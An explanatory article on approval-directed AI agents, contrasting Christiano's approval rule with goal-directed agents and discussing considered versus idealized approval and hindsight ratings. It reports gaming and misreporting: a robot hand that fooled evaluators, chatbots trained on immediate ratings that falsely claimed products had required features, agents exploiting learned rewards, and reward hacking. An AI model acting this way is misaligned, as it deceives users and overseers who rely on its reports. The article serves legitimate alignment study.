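# Approval and Endorsement by the Principal as an Alignment Target

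## Choosing actions by the overseer's approval: the basic idea

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Part of the work is the technical problem of reliably giving a machine any aim at all, and another part is deciding which aim to give it. Candidates include an objective that programmers write down, the user's instructions, the user's preferences about how the world turns out, a moral theory, and a particular person's approval. A system that aims at approval predicts how that person would rate each available action as a thing for the system to do, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating.

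The principal is the person or body on whose behalf an AI system acts. The overseer is whoever rates the system's actions. Often they are the same person, but a company can be the principal and leave the rating to an employee, a contractor or another AI system. A system may also serve many principals who disagree. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critical survey of the field's assumptions, reports a common view that the system should then maximize the satisfaction of the principals' aggregate preferences. The approval proposal starts from the simpler case of one overseer and one machine.

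### Rewards, scores and ratings

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The learner is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent has to discover which actions bring reward, because nobody tells it which action was right. In the standard setting, it learns to collect as much reward as possible over time, so a chess program rewarded only for winning can learn to give up its queen for a checkmate ten moves later. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state.

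The reward can come from people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers of language models ask people to compare or score a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward.

In principle, a system can choose an action by listing its options, scoring each and taking the one with the highest score. A goal-directed agent scores an action by how well it expects the results to serve some objective, while an approval-directed agent uses the rating it expects the overseer would give the action itself.

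### Hugh and Arthur

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, stated the rule in December 2014 in *Approval directed agents*, an essay that the wiki Arbital later carried. It has two characters, a human called Hugh and an artificial agent called Arthur. For each action he could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it if Hugh considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In symbols, with R(a) for the rating Hugh would give action a after that consideration:

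chosen action = the a that maximizes E[R(a)]

The E stands for expectation, an average over everything Arthur is unsure of, weighted by the probability he assigns to each possibility. Arthur usually predicts the rating Hugh would give instead of asking for one, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs and, in Christiano's picture, spend his time relaxing.

Suppose Dana runs a bakery, and her AI assistant has received a flour supplier's contract with a clause that renews it automatically for two years. The assistant thinks it 60% likely that Dana already agreed to the clause by phone and 40% likely that she has never heard of it. It predicts these ratings from her, on a scale from 0 to 1:

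| Action | Rating if Dana agreed to the clause | Rating if she did not | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign the contract as it stands | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Point out the clause to Dana and wait | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| Strike the clause and return the contract | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

The assistant points out the clause and waits. It never calculates which option would leave the bakery with the most money. Dana presumably cares about that, and her concern affects the assistant's choice through the ratings she would give.

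The result depends on how Dana uses the scale. Suppose she gave a 1 to whichever action was best in the circumstances and a 0 to the others. Signing is the best action if she agreed to the clause, so its expected rating would be 0.6, compared with 0.4 for asking. The assistant would sign, and in four cases out of ten it would commit her to two years of flour on terms she had never seen.

Christiano makes the same point with a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse if he drives across, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always rates the optimal action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur drives across, since crossing is 99% likely to be optimal. Hugh can prevent this by rating the action on what Arthur knew at the time, so that crossing gets a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He can also make the ratings reflect the stakes,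 by rating crossing very low if the bridge would collapse and penalizing needless caution only slightly. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both, and that this gets easier the better Hugh understands Arthur's thinking and the possibilities Arthur is considering. If Arthur could predict Hugh's ratings perfectly, none of this would matter, and approval-direction would amount to doing exactly what Hugh instructs.

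### What the word "approval" leaves open

A designer building for approval must decide what the overseer rates. In Christiano's rule it is a single action, such as sending Dana a message about the clause. It could also be a plan, such as asking Dana, negotiating with the supplier and signing by Friday, or a result, such as a signed contract without the clause. These ratings can easily differ. Dana might be delighted with the result and then learn that the assistant got it by lying to the supplier, an action she would have rated close to zero. A single action can also be as large as a whole email or as small as one step in a calculation. Christiano suggests, for example, that Hugh might rate a chess program's choices about which lines to explore instead of its moves.

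Dana can rate a proposed action before the assistant carries it out, based only on a description, or afterwards, with hindsight. By then, though, the action may have changed her circumstances and perhaps her opinion. The rating can also be hypothetical, as in Christiano's rule, where the assistant predicts how she would rate the action, even if nobody ever asks her. A working system can combine these approaches. For example, an operator might review a small random sample of proposed actions, while the system chooses every action as if it will be reviewed.

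Naming the overseer does not fully specify whose rating counts. Dana at the end of a long shift, Dana after an afternoon with the contract, Dana a year from now, and Dana with a lawyer and several AI assistants may give the same action four different ratings. Christiano's phrase "at length" already refers to a more considered rating than the overseer might give in her current state. He also expected the overseer to change: Arthur might advise Hugh on how to define a better one, or serve as the overseer for a more powerful successor.

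### Three ways to build it

The rule doesn't specify how to build a machine intelligent enough to follow it. Christiano set that problem aside by supposing that a black box already did the hard thinking, and asked what code one would have to write around it. He considered three cases, which range from easy to hard depending on how many human concepts the box shares with its users.

In the easiest case, the box answers questions in ordinary language and can assign a probability to any sentence. The program describes a situation in which Hugh understands what is going on, someone asks him how good action a is "on a scale from 0 to 1", and he has a few hours to decide. The program uses the box to predict Hugh's answer for every available action, then takes the action with the highest expected answer. Replacing Hugh with a more capable overseer only requires rewording the description. Such a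 box was a thought experiment in 2014. Present-day language models can respond to questions of this kind, but a fluent answer may not accurately predict what Hugh would conclude after those few hours.

At the other extreme, the box understands only perfectly precise statements, such as that a particular algorithm returns a particular output on a given input. It does not understand "Hugh" or "good", so the designer needs a formal definition of approval. Christiano (2012) had already tried something close to this in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, which used an imagined process of reflection to define a mathematically precise goal for an AI system. His summary in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is roughly to take an emulation of a human (a computer model of a particular brain), put it in a hypothetical environment with access to powerful resources,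 and adopt whatever values it eventually decides on. The AI system would not have to run the emulation. It could reason about what the emulation would conclude, much as a programmer can often tell what a program will do without running it. One commenter on the post doubted that this would hold in practice and worried that an AI system might consume enormous resources to find the answer.

Christiano wrote that nobody would want to run an AI with the values laid out in the 2012 definition. The definition was still useful because it was precise enough for people to raise precise objections. The same method can define an approval function if the imagined person reflects on an action and rates it. Christiano was hesitant about these definitions but found it promising that any progress was possible in such an extreme case.

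The remaining option is learning from labelled examples. The box is given pairs of inputs and outputs and predicts the output for a new input, so "Hugh's approval" is defined only by the ratings Hugh supplies. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of two sequences, his observations and the approval of possible actions at each time step. At each step he takes the action with the highest predicted approval and records his next observation. Hugh may rate any action at any time, and Arthur updates the model. Christiano gives a modest example from his own programming. He had written a function that used a mediocre rule of thumb to choose between two methods for the next step of an optimization. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B", trained a model to predict his label, and used that model to choose between A, B and asking him for more labels.

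Christiano was less comfortable with this version and would not have used it where the stakes were high. A sufficiently clever Arthur will work out that "approval" refers to whatever someone later types in, and someone other than Hugh might type it. Still, this version is the closest to how engineers train AI systems. In a later post, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano preferred supervised learning, which is training on labelled examples, because it turned a speculative scheme into "something we could literally build today." But a real Hugh has to produce the labels, and he can't reflect for as long as the designer likes, as an imagined Hugh could. Christiano had in mind periods of around a week, with existing AI systems to help Hugh.

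### The link to indirect normativity

The 2012 title borrows the term "indirect normativity" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means describing how to tell what is good and leaving the machine to work out what the description implies, whereas a designer who takes the direct route writes down what is good and has the machine pursue it. In a talk to a general audience, excerpted on the page *Nick Bostrom TED talk* from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Bostrom dismisses the idea of listing everything people care about, let alone spelling it out in a programming language. He would rather have an AI that uses its intelligence to learn what people value and is motivated to pursue those values "or to perform actions that it predicts we would approve of."

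Bostrom mentions the two motivations in one breath. Christiano pulls them apart in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, with two functions:

U(w) = the score a person would give the whole world w once they had reflected on it under ideal conditions

U′(a) = the score the same person would give the single action a once they had reflected on it under ideal conditions

Both are indirect, because each defines goodness through a person's judgement. To act on U, a machine needs the expected value of U given that it does a, which Christiano writes E[U(w) | do(a)]. To calculate this, someone has to specify which worlds are possible, how probable they are, and what it means to suppose that the machine "does" a. That last question is disputed in decision theory, the study of rational choice. With U′, the machine just looks for the action with the highest expected U′(a), and the person imagined to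 be reflecting can sort out the decision theory along the way. Christiano concedes that this feels like a bit of a cheat. The machine must still be able to reason about consequences, but its designers don't have to commit in advance to one theory of how to do it.

The two functions also require very different amounts of reflection. A person might have to become far wiser than anyone alive to judge a whole future, which may span billions of years and contain societies very strange to us. Christiano argues that to judge an action well enough to guide a machine, the person only needs to know what the machine knows. He imagines an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Enough reflection would reveal which one, but the AI can only act on its own evidence and the time it has to think. An overseer who thinks at least that long, with at least that much evidence, is good enough,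 because predicting the overseer's verdict is then as useful to the AI as predicting where the diamond is. This is why Christiano thought people could start with simple agents and simple overseers and improve both together, provided the early overseers approve of moving to stronger ones and can recognize a real improvement.

Under this proposal, designers would have fewer things to get right before switching a system on, since they need neither a complete account of human values nor a settled theory of rational choice. Failures might also be milder, since Christiano expects that if Hugh is careless and rates actions superficially, Arthur will be lackadaisical rather than hostile. However, Hugh may rate a bad action highly because he does not understand it, and a system trained on his judgements may learn to exploit his mistakes or to influence him. Arthur takes an action only if it looks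 good to both of them, so the weaker of the two limits how good his decisions can be. Arthur may also need to do a good deal of internal goal-directed reasoning to predict approval well. Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without such reasoning.

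## Approving actions compared with preferring outcomes

Let V(a) be the overseer's rating of action a, and let U(o) measure how good an outcome o is. The two rules are then:

approval-directed agent: choose the a that maximizes V(a)

goal-directed agent: choose the a that maximizes Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The Σ stands for a sum over all possible outcomes, and P(o | a) is the probability the agent assigns to outcome o if it does a. The goal-directed agent therefore maximizes its own expectation of U. The approval rule mentions neither outcomes nor probabilities, but an overseer usually has both in mind when rating an action. In the Arbital copy of his essay, Christiano advises Hugh to rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. Suppose Hugh does this by weighing each outcome by how likely he thinks it is. If Q(o | a) is his probability for outcome o, his rating is

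V(a) = Σ Q(o | a) × U(o)

This is also an expected utility. If both rules use the same U, they differ only in whose beliefs they use to predict the action's results.

Suppose a chess program is considering a queen sacrifice. The program estimates that the sacrifice has an 80% chance of winning the game, while its overseer estimates 30%. For a quiet alternative, the program estimates 55% and the overseer 60%. If only winning counts, a goal-directed program uses its own estimates and sacrifices the queen. An approval-directed program uses the overseer's estimates and plays the quiet move. If the program's estimates are right, deferring to the overseer lowers its chance of winning by 25 percentage points. If the overseer's are right, deferring raises it by 30. Christiano accepts the possible loss as a limitation of his proposal. An overseer can easily mistake a brilliant move for a blunder,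 as expert commentators did with Move 37 of the Go program AlphaGo. But if the program could show the overseer why the sacrifice works, and the overseer's estimate rose to 80%, both programs would choose it.

### Beliefs inside the ratings

Overseers can also be wrong about what an action was. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe behaviour by its features, the high-level properties that a person cares about. The behaviour's true value is the sum of each feature's strength multiplied by how much the person likes that feature. The person's rating is calculated the same way, but with the strengths the person believes the features have. In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes thought it had done so when the hand was only in front of the ball. In those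 cases, the feature "ball grasped" had a true strength of 0 and a believed strength of 1, so the evaluators rewarded the behaviour as if the hand had grasped the ball.

Lang and Forré propose modelling what the evaluator believed, so that a learning system can attribute her praise to grasping. Even an exact model of her beliefs may leave her values ambiguous. If she always believes that a firm grasp is also gentle, the system can't tell from her ratings which of the two qualities she likes. The ambiguity disappears when her beliefs vary enough to cover the combinations of features that can occur.

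Beliefs about the future cause a similar problem. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and must choose between two short clips of its behaviour. In clip A, the robot moves to the left edge of a grid. Clip B takes twice as long and follows another route. A person who believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, will prefer A, even if the left edge is a dead end. Marklund and Van Roy score each clip by the rewards collected so far plus the person's possibly mistaken estimate of the rewards still to come.

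They assume that a reward function can express what the person wants from the whole future, and that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They then prove that if a reward function and a set of estimates together fit all the person's choices, the reward function expresses the person's actual goal, even where the estimates are mistaken. In chess, for example, a person may keep choosing clips in which the opponent loses the queen, and a learner could still work out that the person only wants to win.

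A system that separated the person's goal from their mistaken map of the grid could keep the goal, correct the map and send the robot by a route that works. That system would be a goal-directed agent with a learned utility function U. An approval-directed agent predicts the rating the person would give based on the wrong map, so it sends the robot into the dead end.

Using such ratings as rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning creates a different problem. Each rating already includes the expected future, so an agent that adds up many ratings counts the same future more than once. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates this with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0 per step. It occasionally reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step, and from there it can reach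 a goal with a large reward M before starting again.

If M is 1,000 and an attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average, and an agent that always moves on gets an average reward of about 9.8 per step. Now suppose the learned reward also includes the overseer's pleasure at seeing the agent so close to the goal, so that the intermediate state gives a reward of 50 per step instead of −1. The agent then does better by staying there, at 50 per step, than by completing cycles, at about 10.3, so it never moves on. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight mixing of this kind has the same effect if M is large enough and the agent rarely leaves the common state. They point to a system trained on learned rewards in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. It climbed to the top rung of a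 ladder and stayed there, although it needed to go on and fetch a key.

An approval-directed agent avoids this trap if it uses each rating only to choose the current action. In the intermediate state, an overseer who wants the agent to reach the goal will rate moving on higher than staying. Some evidence suggests that people naturally give feedback this way. According to Marklund and colleagues, Ho and co-workers found in 2015 that people often score an action by comparing it with the best one available rather than by its immediate reward.

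### The bridge in numbers

In Christiano's bridge example, with its 1% chance of collapse, the result depends on how Hugh rates the two options:

| Hugh's scale | Action | Rating if the bridge is sound (99%) | Rating if it would collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the best action scores | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Take the detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Scores reflect the stakes | Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
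| | Take the detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |

On the first scale, a needless detour scores as badly as a fatal crossing, so Arthur crosses. On the second, the detour scores only 0.005 lower than crossing when the bridge is sound, so Arthur takes the detour whenever the chance of collapse is above 0.5%.

Christiano's other remedy is for Hugh to rate the action based on what Arthur knew. Given the same stakes, the detour then gets a 1 whether or not the bridge is sound. Here Hugh does the averaging himself, using Arthur's 1%, so he has to know what Arthur knew.

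Hugh already knows how each action would turn out, so if his scores reflect the stakes, his rating of an action is the utility of its outcome. Arthur averages over the ratings Hugh might give and gets the same expected utility that a goal-directed agent would calculate. More generally, the two rules agree if the agent trusts the overseer's probabilities enough to adopt them once it learns them. Averaging over everything the overseer might know then gives the agent's own expected utility. In the chess game, the rules disagree because the program thinks the overseer is mistaken.

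Hugh can also use a rating to encourage a useful habit. Christiano suggests that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes have Arthur stop and consult the real Hugh, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. Asking may waste time on that occasion, but it means Arthur will also ask when he wrongly believes he knows.

### How much the overseer has to know

In the example of the two boxes, an overseer needs to know only as much as the AI to give a useful rating. Suppose the AI's evidence makes it 70% likely that the diamond is in box A. An overseer with the same evidence rates A higher, so the AI picks A, as it would if it were looking for the diamond. An overseer who had opened both boxes would know where the diamond is, but the AI can't predict what he found. It expects a 70% chance that he will favour A, so it still picks A. But an overseer who knew less than the AI might think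 B more likely. If the AI predicted this, it would pick B and find the diamond only 30% of the time.

An overseer of single actions therefore needs to know no more than the AI does, but the knowledge needed to judge whole futures has no such limit. A goal-directed agent may find a plan that leads to a world nobody had considered, and U has to score that world correctly. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano argues that scoring it would probably require first settling every open question about what kind of society people want. The designer also has to express values as numbers and decide how to treat infinite values or tiny chances of enormous ones. With V, the overseer can reject a repugnant action even if the current theory supports it.

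The overseer may still find it very hard to know everything the AI knows, and Christiano leaves open whether AI assistants can explain enough. Sharing the facts doesn't settle questions of value either. If an action will have effects for centuries, an overseer who rates by consequences needs some view of how good those effects would be, because the sum in V(a) covers the same outcomes as the sum in the goal-directed rule. But he can make a provisional judgement, such as approving of gathering more information or keeping a choice open, before he has ranked the futures that might follow.

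### Reasons that outcomes leave out

An overseer doesn't have to rate actions by their consequences. Dana might rate a change to the flour contract very low because it is illegal or breaks a promise to the supplier, however much money it would save. Sen (1997) points out in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. Dana may enjoy haggling with an old friend over the price of eggs and dislike the idea of a machine doing it for her, even if the price would be the same. Sen adds that people sometimes have to choose before they have finished judging. An overseer who must rate an action by a deadline is in the same position.

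The forum post *Consequentialism & corrigibility* distinguishes preferences about the state of the world after a course of action, or long after it, from preferences that can also depend on what happens during it. Its author still sees very good reasons to expect powerful AI systems to act on preferences about the distant future, and criticizes people who think they can build a powerful AI that never does so.

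A defender of U can reply that outcomes can include these reasons, a move philosophers call consequentializing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* explains, a broken promise counts only through its effects if an outcome consists only of what an act causes. But if the outcome is everything that would be true if the agent did the act, the broken promise is part of the outcome and can lower the outcome's score.

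This still doesn't capture how most people think about promises. They believe it would be wrong for Abe to break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, although one broken promise is better than two. The usual solution is to give each agent a separate ranking, so that Abe's broken promise counts for more in Abe's ranking than in a bystander's. A designer writing U for Dana's assistant would face the same problem with lies. If U treats every lie as equally bad, the assistant should lie to a supplier whenever this would prevent two other assistants from lying. If U counts only the assistant's own lies, it should still tell one today to avoid telling two tomorrow. Dana can avoid both results by rating the lie itself close to zero.

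With enough adjustments, U can reproduce a very wide range of verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one method, which ranks outcomes by how morally good the acts that produce them are. This sets U(outcome of a) equal to V(a), so the two rules always choose the same action. Some philosophers conclude that the distinction between theories based on outcomes and other moral theories is empty. The distinction still matters to a designer because this method needs V as an input, so someone has to judge the acts first.

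The method also fails if the verdicts are circular, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. Numerical ratings don't solve this, because no three numbers can be ordered that way. They do have an advantage when every available act is wrong, because Dana can give all the options very low scores to alert the assistant to the problem. But an assistant that always takes the highest-scoring option will still do one of the wrong acts, unless asking Dana is on the list.

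### From a chess move to a fulfilling life

Between wanting a particular move and wanting a particular future, people want many smaller things. In Arbital's *Act based agents*, Christiano lists the preferences he might have when a machine chooses a chess move for him. They form a ladder from narrow to broad, and with each step the machine has more to work out for itself:

| What the preference is about | Christiano's example | What the machine has to work out |
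|---|---|---|
| The move | Castling looks best | How to carry out the move |
| Its consequences | Not losing the bishop | Which moves protect the bishop |
| The game | Winning | Which moves win |
| Immediate effects of the result | Respect for his research team | What earns respect |
| Distant effects | A fulfilling life | What makes his life fulfilling |

The ladder also extends down to preferences about the individual steps of thinking behind a move. A machine that castles because Christiano prefers it depends on his belief that castling helps to win. A machine that aims to win relies on its own evaluation of moves, so it would play the queen sacrifice it rates at 80%. It still depends on his belief that winning is worthwhile. A machine that aims at respect might calculate that a publicity campaign would earn more of it than chess. Christiano is unsure which of these changes matters most,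 or how far up the ladder small errors stay harmless.

He calls agents "act-based" if they serve their users' short-term instrumental preferences, meaning what the users want in the near future, largely as a means to something else. The list in Arbital includes approval-directed agents; imitation learners, which take the action the user would tell them to take; and narrow value learners, which take the action the user would prefer.

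A narrow value learner works with small outcomes. In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, Christiano's example is a system that learns its user wants an appointment on Tuesday and doesn't want to inconvenience anyone. It can use its own beliefs about people's calendars to arrange this, but it won't cancel the appointment even if it calculates that the user's life would go better with a different career. An ambitious value learner might cancel it, because it learns what the user wants in the very long run, and it could go on pursuing that after the user's death.

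Christiano raises the objection that a clever enough machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and that people will eventually want to use them. He replies that a machine could accomplish a lot by serving some of people's instrumental preferences, such as staying in effective control of their AI systems, acquiring resources, and understanding the world and their own wishes better. The machine could use all its ingenuity to pursue these aims and leave more distant goals to its users. It would need a reliable concept of "meaningful control", but it wouldn't have to resolve questions on which people's intuitions conflict.

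A short-term preference can still take a long time to work out. Wei Dai (2019) writes in *List of resolved confusions about IDA* that Christiano usually uses "preferences" to mean what people would want after thinking for a long time with helpful AI assistants, which may differ from what they would say now. A commenter on the list compares this to the chess program AlphaZero, which uses a neural network to suggest moves and then searches through possible continuations. The network's first suggestion is like a short-term preference, and the move chosen after an enormous search is like a short-term preference on reflection. Ideally, a preference on reflection would depend on the true probability of winning after each move. An overseer who could reflect that well would know how often the queen sacrifice wins, and the program would lose nothing by following the overseer's rating.

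## First-glance approval, considered approval and idealized approval

Dana's assistant suggests putting her bakery's $40,000 reserve into a scheme that lends restaurants money to buy ovens. The proposal is persuasive and promises 15% a year. Dana reads it between two customers and loves it. That evening, she spends an hour with the contract and finds that fees would cut the return to 9% and that she couldn't withdraw the money for three years. Her own oven will probably fail next year, and with her reserve locked up, she would have to borrow $40,000 from her bank at 18% a year to replace it. She would earn $3,600 a year from the scheme and pay the bank $7,200 in interest, so she turns the plan down.

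A Dana who knew everything would also know when the oven will fail. If it has four good years left, she won't need the loan, and the scheme will pay better than her savings account. Her approval therefore comes in three grades:

| Grade | Definition | Dana's rating of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| First-glance approval | The rating she gives as soon as she has read the proposal | 0.9 |
| Considered approval | The rating she would give after a stated, limited amount of thought and help (here, an hour with the contract) | 0.2 |
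| Idealized approval | The rating she would give after unlimited reflection or with full information | 0.9 if the oven will last, 0.1 if it won't |

The assistant doesn't know how long the oven will last either. If it thinks the oven has a 10% chance of outlasting the contract, it expects a fully informed Dana to rate the plan 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which is close to the rating she gave after an hour. As in the example of the two boxes, facts that only the overseer knows make little difference to what the machine does.

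Unlimited reflection could also change what Dana wants. After a century of reading and argument, she might conclude that nobody should run a business for profit. She would then rate the plan close to zero whatever happened to the oven, along with most of the assistant's other work for the bakery. An assistant that acted on that prediction would serve someone with very different aims from the Dana who owns the bakery.

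### What a designer has to specify

V(a; c) is the overseer's rating of a after reflecting under conditions c. A designer who wants considered approval has to choose c. Idealized approval is the limit of V(a; c) as time and information grow without bound, and that limit exists only if the ratings converge.

One of the conditions is how much time Dana has. In ten minutes, she might find the fees but miss the three-year lock-in. Another is how much information she has, which may be only the brochure or everything the assistant knows, including the oven's repair history. She may also have help from an accountant, or from the AI system that wrote the proposal and might argue for it. Her surroundings matter too, since she may judge differently at a quiet desk than with a salesman waiting for her signature.

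The designer must also say who Dana is. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano treats defining "the user" as largely a question about how machines learn concepts. He finds "reflection" a trickier philosophical problem, because it is unclear how to infer from a person's behaviour what they "really" want or what they would do if they made no mistakes. He prefers to describe an explicit process of reflection and use the verdict a person reaches at the end.

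A description might also pick out the wrong overseer. An intelligent overseer with their own aims would have a reason to approve only of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, since he would otherwise notice the error and fix it. Christiano thinks a faulty description of Hugh is much more likely to fail harmlessly than to pick out such an overseer.

Christiano suggested a few hours of reflection at a desk under normal conditions. He worried that a person who thought for a very long time might reach surprising conclusions, and that the thinking itself might change their priorities. They might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that they were living in a simulation. He considered this a particularly severe problem for his own 2012 definition, because it relied on an outlandish process of reflection.

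A machine can also predict a few hours of thought more easily than a few centuries, and a person has less time to reach ideas that nobody anticipated. More powerful and perhaps more exotic overseers could follow in small steps. If an hour isn't enough, Dana can give her highest rating to "wait until I have talked to the accountant."

### The case for idealizing, and the case against

Idealized approval is closely related to a philosophical theory of value that Joe Carlsmith calls idealizing subjectivism. On this view, something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he describes the view as something like his best guess about the nature of value, then explains why it troubles him.

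His examples show why people find it attractive. Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is an unconscious robot built by mischievous aliens. Betty is passionate about a cause, but would reject that passion if she realized it came from a wish to impress a friend. Ernesto is trapped by a boulder and will die unless he cuts off his own hand, which he really doesn't want to do. All three are making mistakes by their own standards, and a machine that served their first-glance approval would help them make those mistakes. But considered approval could correct all three without unlimited reflection, because Alfred lacks one fact, Betty lacks some self-knowledge, and Ernesto needs to step back from his fear for a moment.

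Full information requires much more. Carlsmith thinks a being with it would be closer to a god than to a well-read human, and he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants a world full of complex patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. He can't explain the appeal beyond saying it is a bit like happiness and mentioning abstract jazz. Present-day Joe would rather create happy puppies playing in the grass, which galaxy Joe considers a ridiculous mistake. No independent truth about value can settle the dispute, because the theory makes the idealized self's attitudes the source of value.

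Learning the same things in a different order might also produce a different idealized self. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic. Someone who read it early might interpret every later book as an egoist would, while someone who read it late might already be too attached to other people for it to have much effect. The two could rate the same action differently even though they had read the same books. In that case V(a; c) has no single limit, and "what Dana would approve of with full information" doesn't pick out one rating.

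One person may also be unable to hold all the relevant perspectives. The philosophers David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) raised objections like this to theories that define a person's good as what they would want with full information. Suppose Dana must compare running a bakery with spending her whole life in a remote monastery. To know what monastic life is like, she would have to experience it as someone who has known little else, which she can't do while remembering all her other possible lives. A defender of these theories can imagine her living each life with her memories of the others blocked, then recovering them all at the end. But she would still have to compare the memories with a single temperament, and she might weigh them differently as a baker than as a nun.

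Someone also has to choose the procedure for reflecting. If Dana chooses it using her present opinions about how to reflect, those opinions escape the scrutiny that all her others receive, and they may well conflict. Using her idealized opinions would be circular, because they depend on which procedure is chosen. Carlsmith points out that brainwashing someone into wanting to maximize paperclips could also leave them convinced that they had discovered the truth. An overseer's approval of a process that has already changed her is therefore weak evidence that the process was sound.

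Carlsmith grants that different ways of reflecting might lead a person to much the same views, as a defender of idealization would hope. He adds that even if the idealized selves don't fully agree, their views may show patterns. Few of his own idealized selves would want to fill the world with helium or eat as many bricks as possible, and he might reasonably trust nearly any of them over his present self. If nine out of ten idealized Danas reject the oven scheme, an assistant can average their ratings, just as it averages over everything else it doesn't know. But the average depends on how many Danas of each kind it includes, so the designer still has to decide which ways of reflecting count.

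Carlsmith's objections are much weaker against considered approval. They concern processes whose output is supposed to define what is valuable. For any such process, he finds he can imagine a better one. If ten copies of him think for a thousand years, he wonders why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. He explicitly sets aside processes that people might run with limited resources, or that they would merely trust more than their current judgement. Dana's hour with the contract is a process of this kind, and it only has to produce better ratings than her glance between customers.

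Her approval after an hour of thought can still depend on the order in which she reads the documents. A designer can at least measure this effect by giving many people the same documents in different orders and comparing their ratings, but nobody can run that test on a being with a brain the size of a galaxy.

### Judging after the consequences

Dana can also give a better-informed rating by waiting to see what happens. If she rates an action beforehand, she has to predict its results, and an assistant can get a better rating by making her predictions too optimistic. *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), tested a way to remove that incentive. After a user has taken the AI system's advice and made a decision, a model of the world simulates the result, and the evaluator sees it before giving a rating.

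The reasoning fits the formula for an overseer who rates by consequences:

rating in foresight = Σ Q(o | a) × U(o)

rating in hindsight, on average = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Q is what the user believes after talking to the AI system, so the system can raise the first rating by misleading her. P comes from the world model. If the designer keeps the system's persuasive claims out of the world model's input, the system can't improve the simulated results by exaggerating. Even if the world model makes mistakes, the system gains nothing by distorting its advice to exploit the user's optimism.

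Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise customers in a shop. In each test, the shop had three products of one kind, such as televisions, described by their price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full list, while the customer had to ask. The customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example, and could buy one of the three or leave without buying. Liang and colleagues scored the customer's true benefit as follows:

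- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature
- for buying a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

A customer who paid $800 when a suitable television was available for $600 would therefore score 0.75.

A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer, gave the ratings and simulated the results. For each advice task, it supplied 10,000 comparisons for training smaller chatbots. When the ratings came immediately after the conversation, customer satisfaction rose during training, but the true benefit fell below zero, meaning that customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while a chatbot trained on hindsight ratings correctly told the customer that none did. Satisfaction and true benefit both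 rose during hindsight training, and results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses.

They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 human participants, who rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 before and after buyers learned whether the product met their needs:

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
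| Immediate satisfaction | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so first-glance approval did not show which chatbot was misleading people. The ratings differed only after customers learned what they had bought. Training on the shop also affected other behaviour. On separate tests for hallucination (false statements that a model makes up), one chatbot's average score went from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training and to 0.43 with training on immediate ratings.

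This is strong evidence that a little information at the right time can improve a rating. But the shop was an easy case, because one fact decided whether a purchase was suitable and the simulation could reveal it at once. For the oven scheme, the world model would have to simulate three years of fees, loan defaults and wear on Dana's oven. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

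Hindsight also changes what the overseer judges. If Dana's oven happens to last, she may praise a plan that was reckless on the evidence available when she chose it. Averaging over many simulated futures reduces the role of luck, but it weights those futures by the world model's probabilities instead of Dana's, as a goal-directed agent would. Her ratings can then again reward a surprising plan because it works. Later experiments found that approval based on outcomes can bring back reward hacking, in which a system gets high scores through behaviour its designers would reject.

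### What AI companies ask of their models

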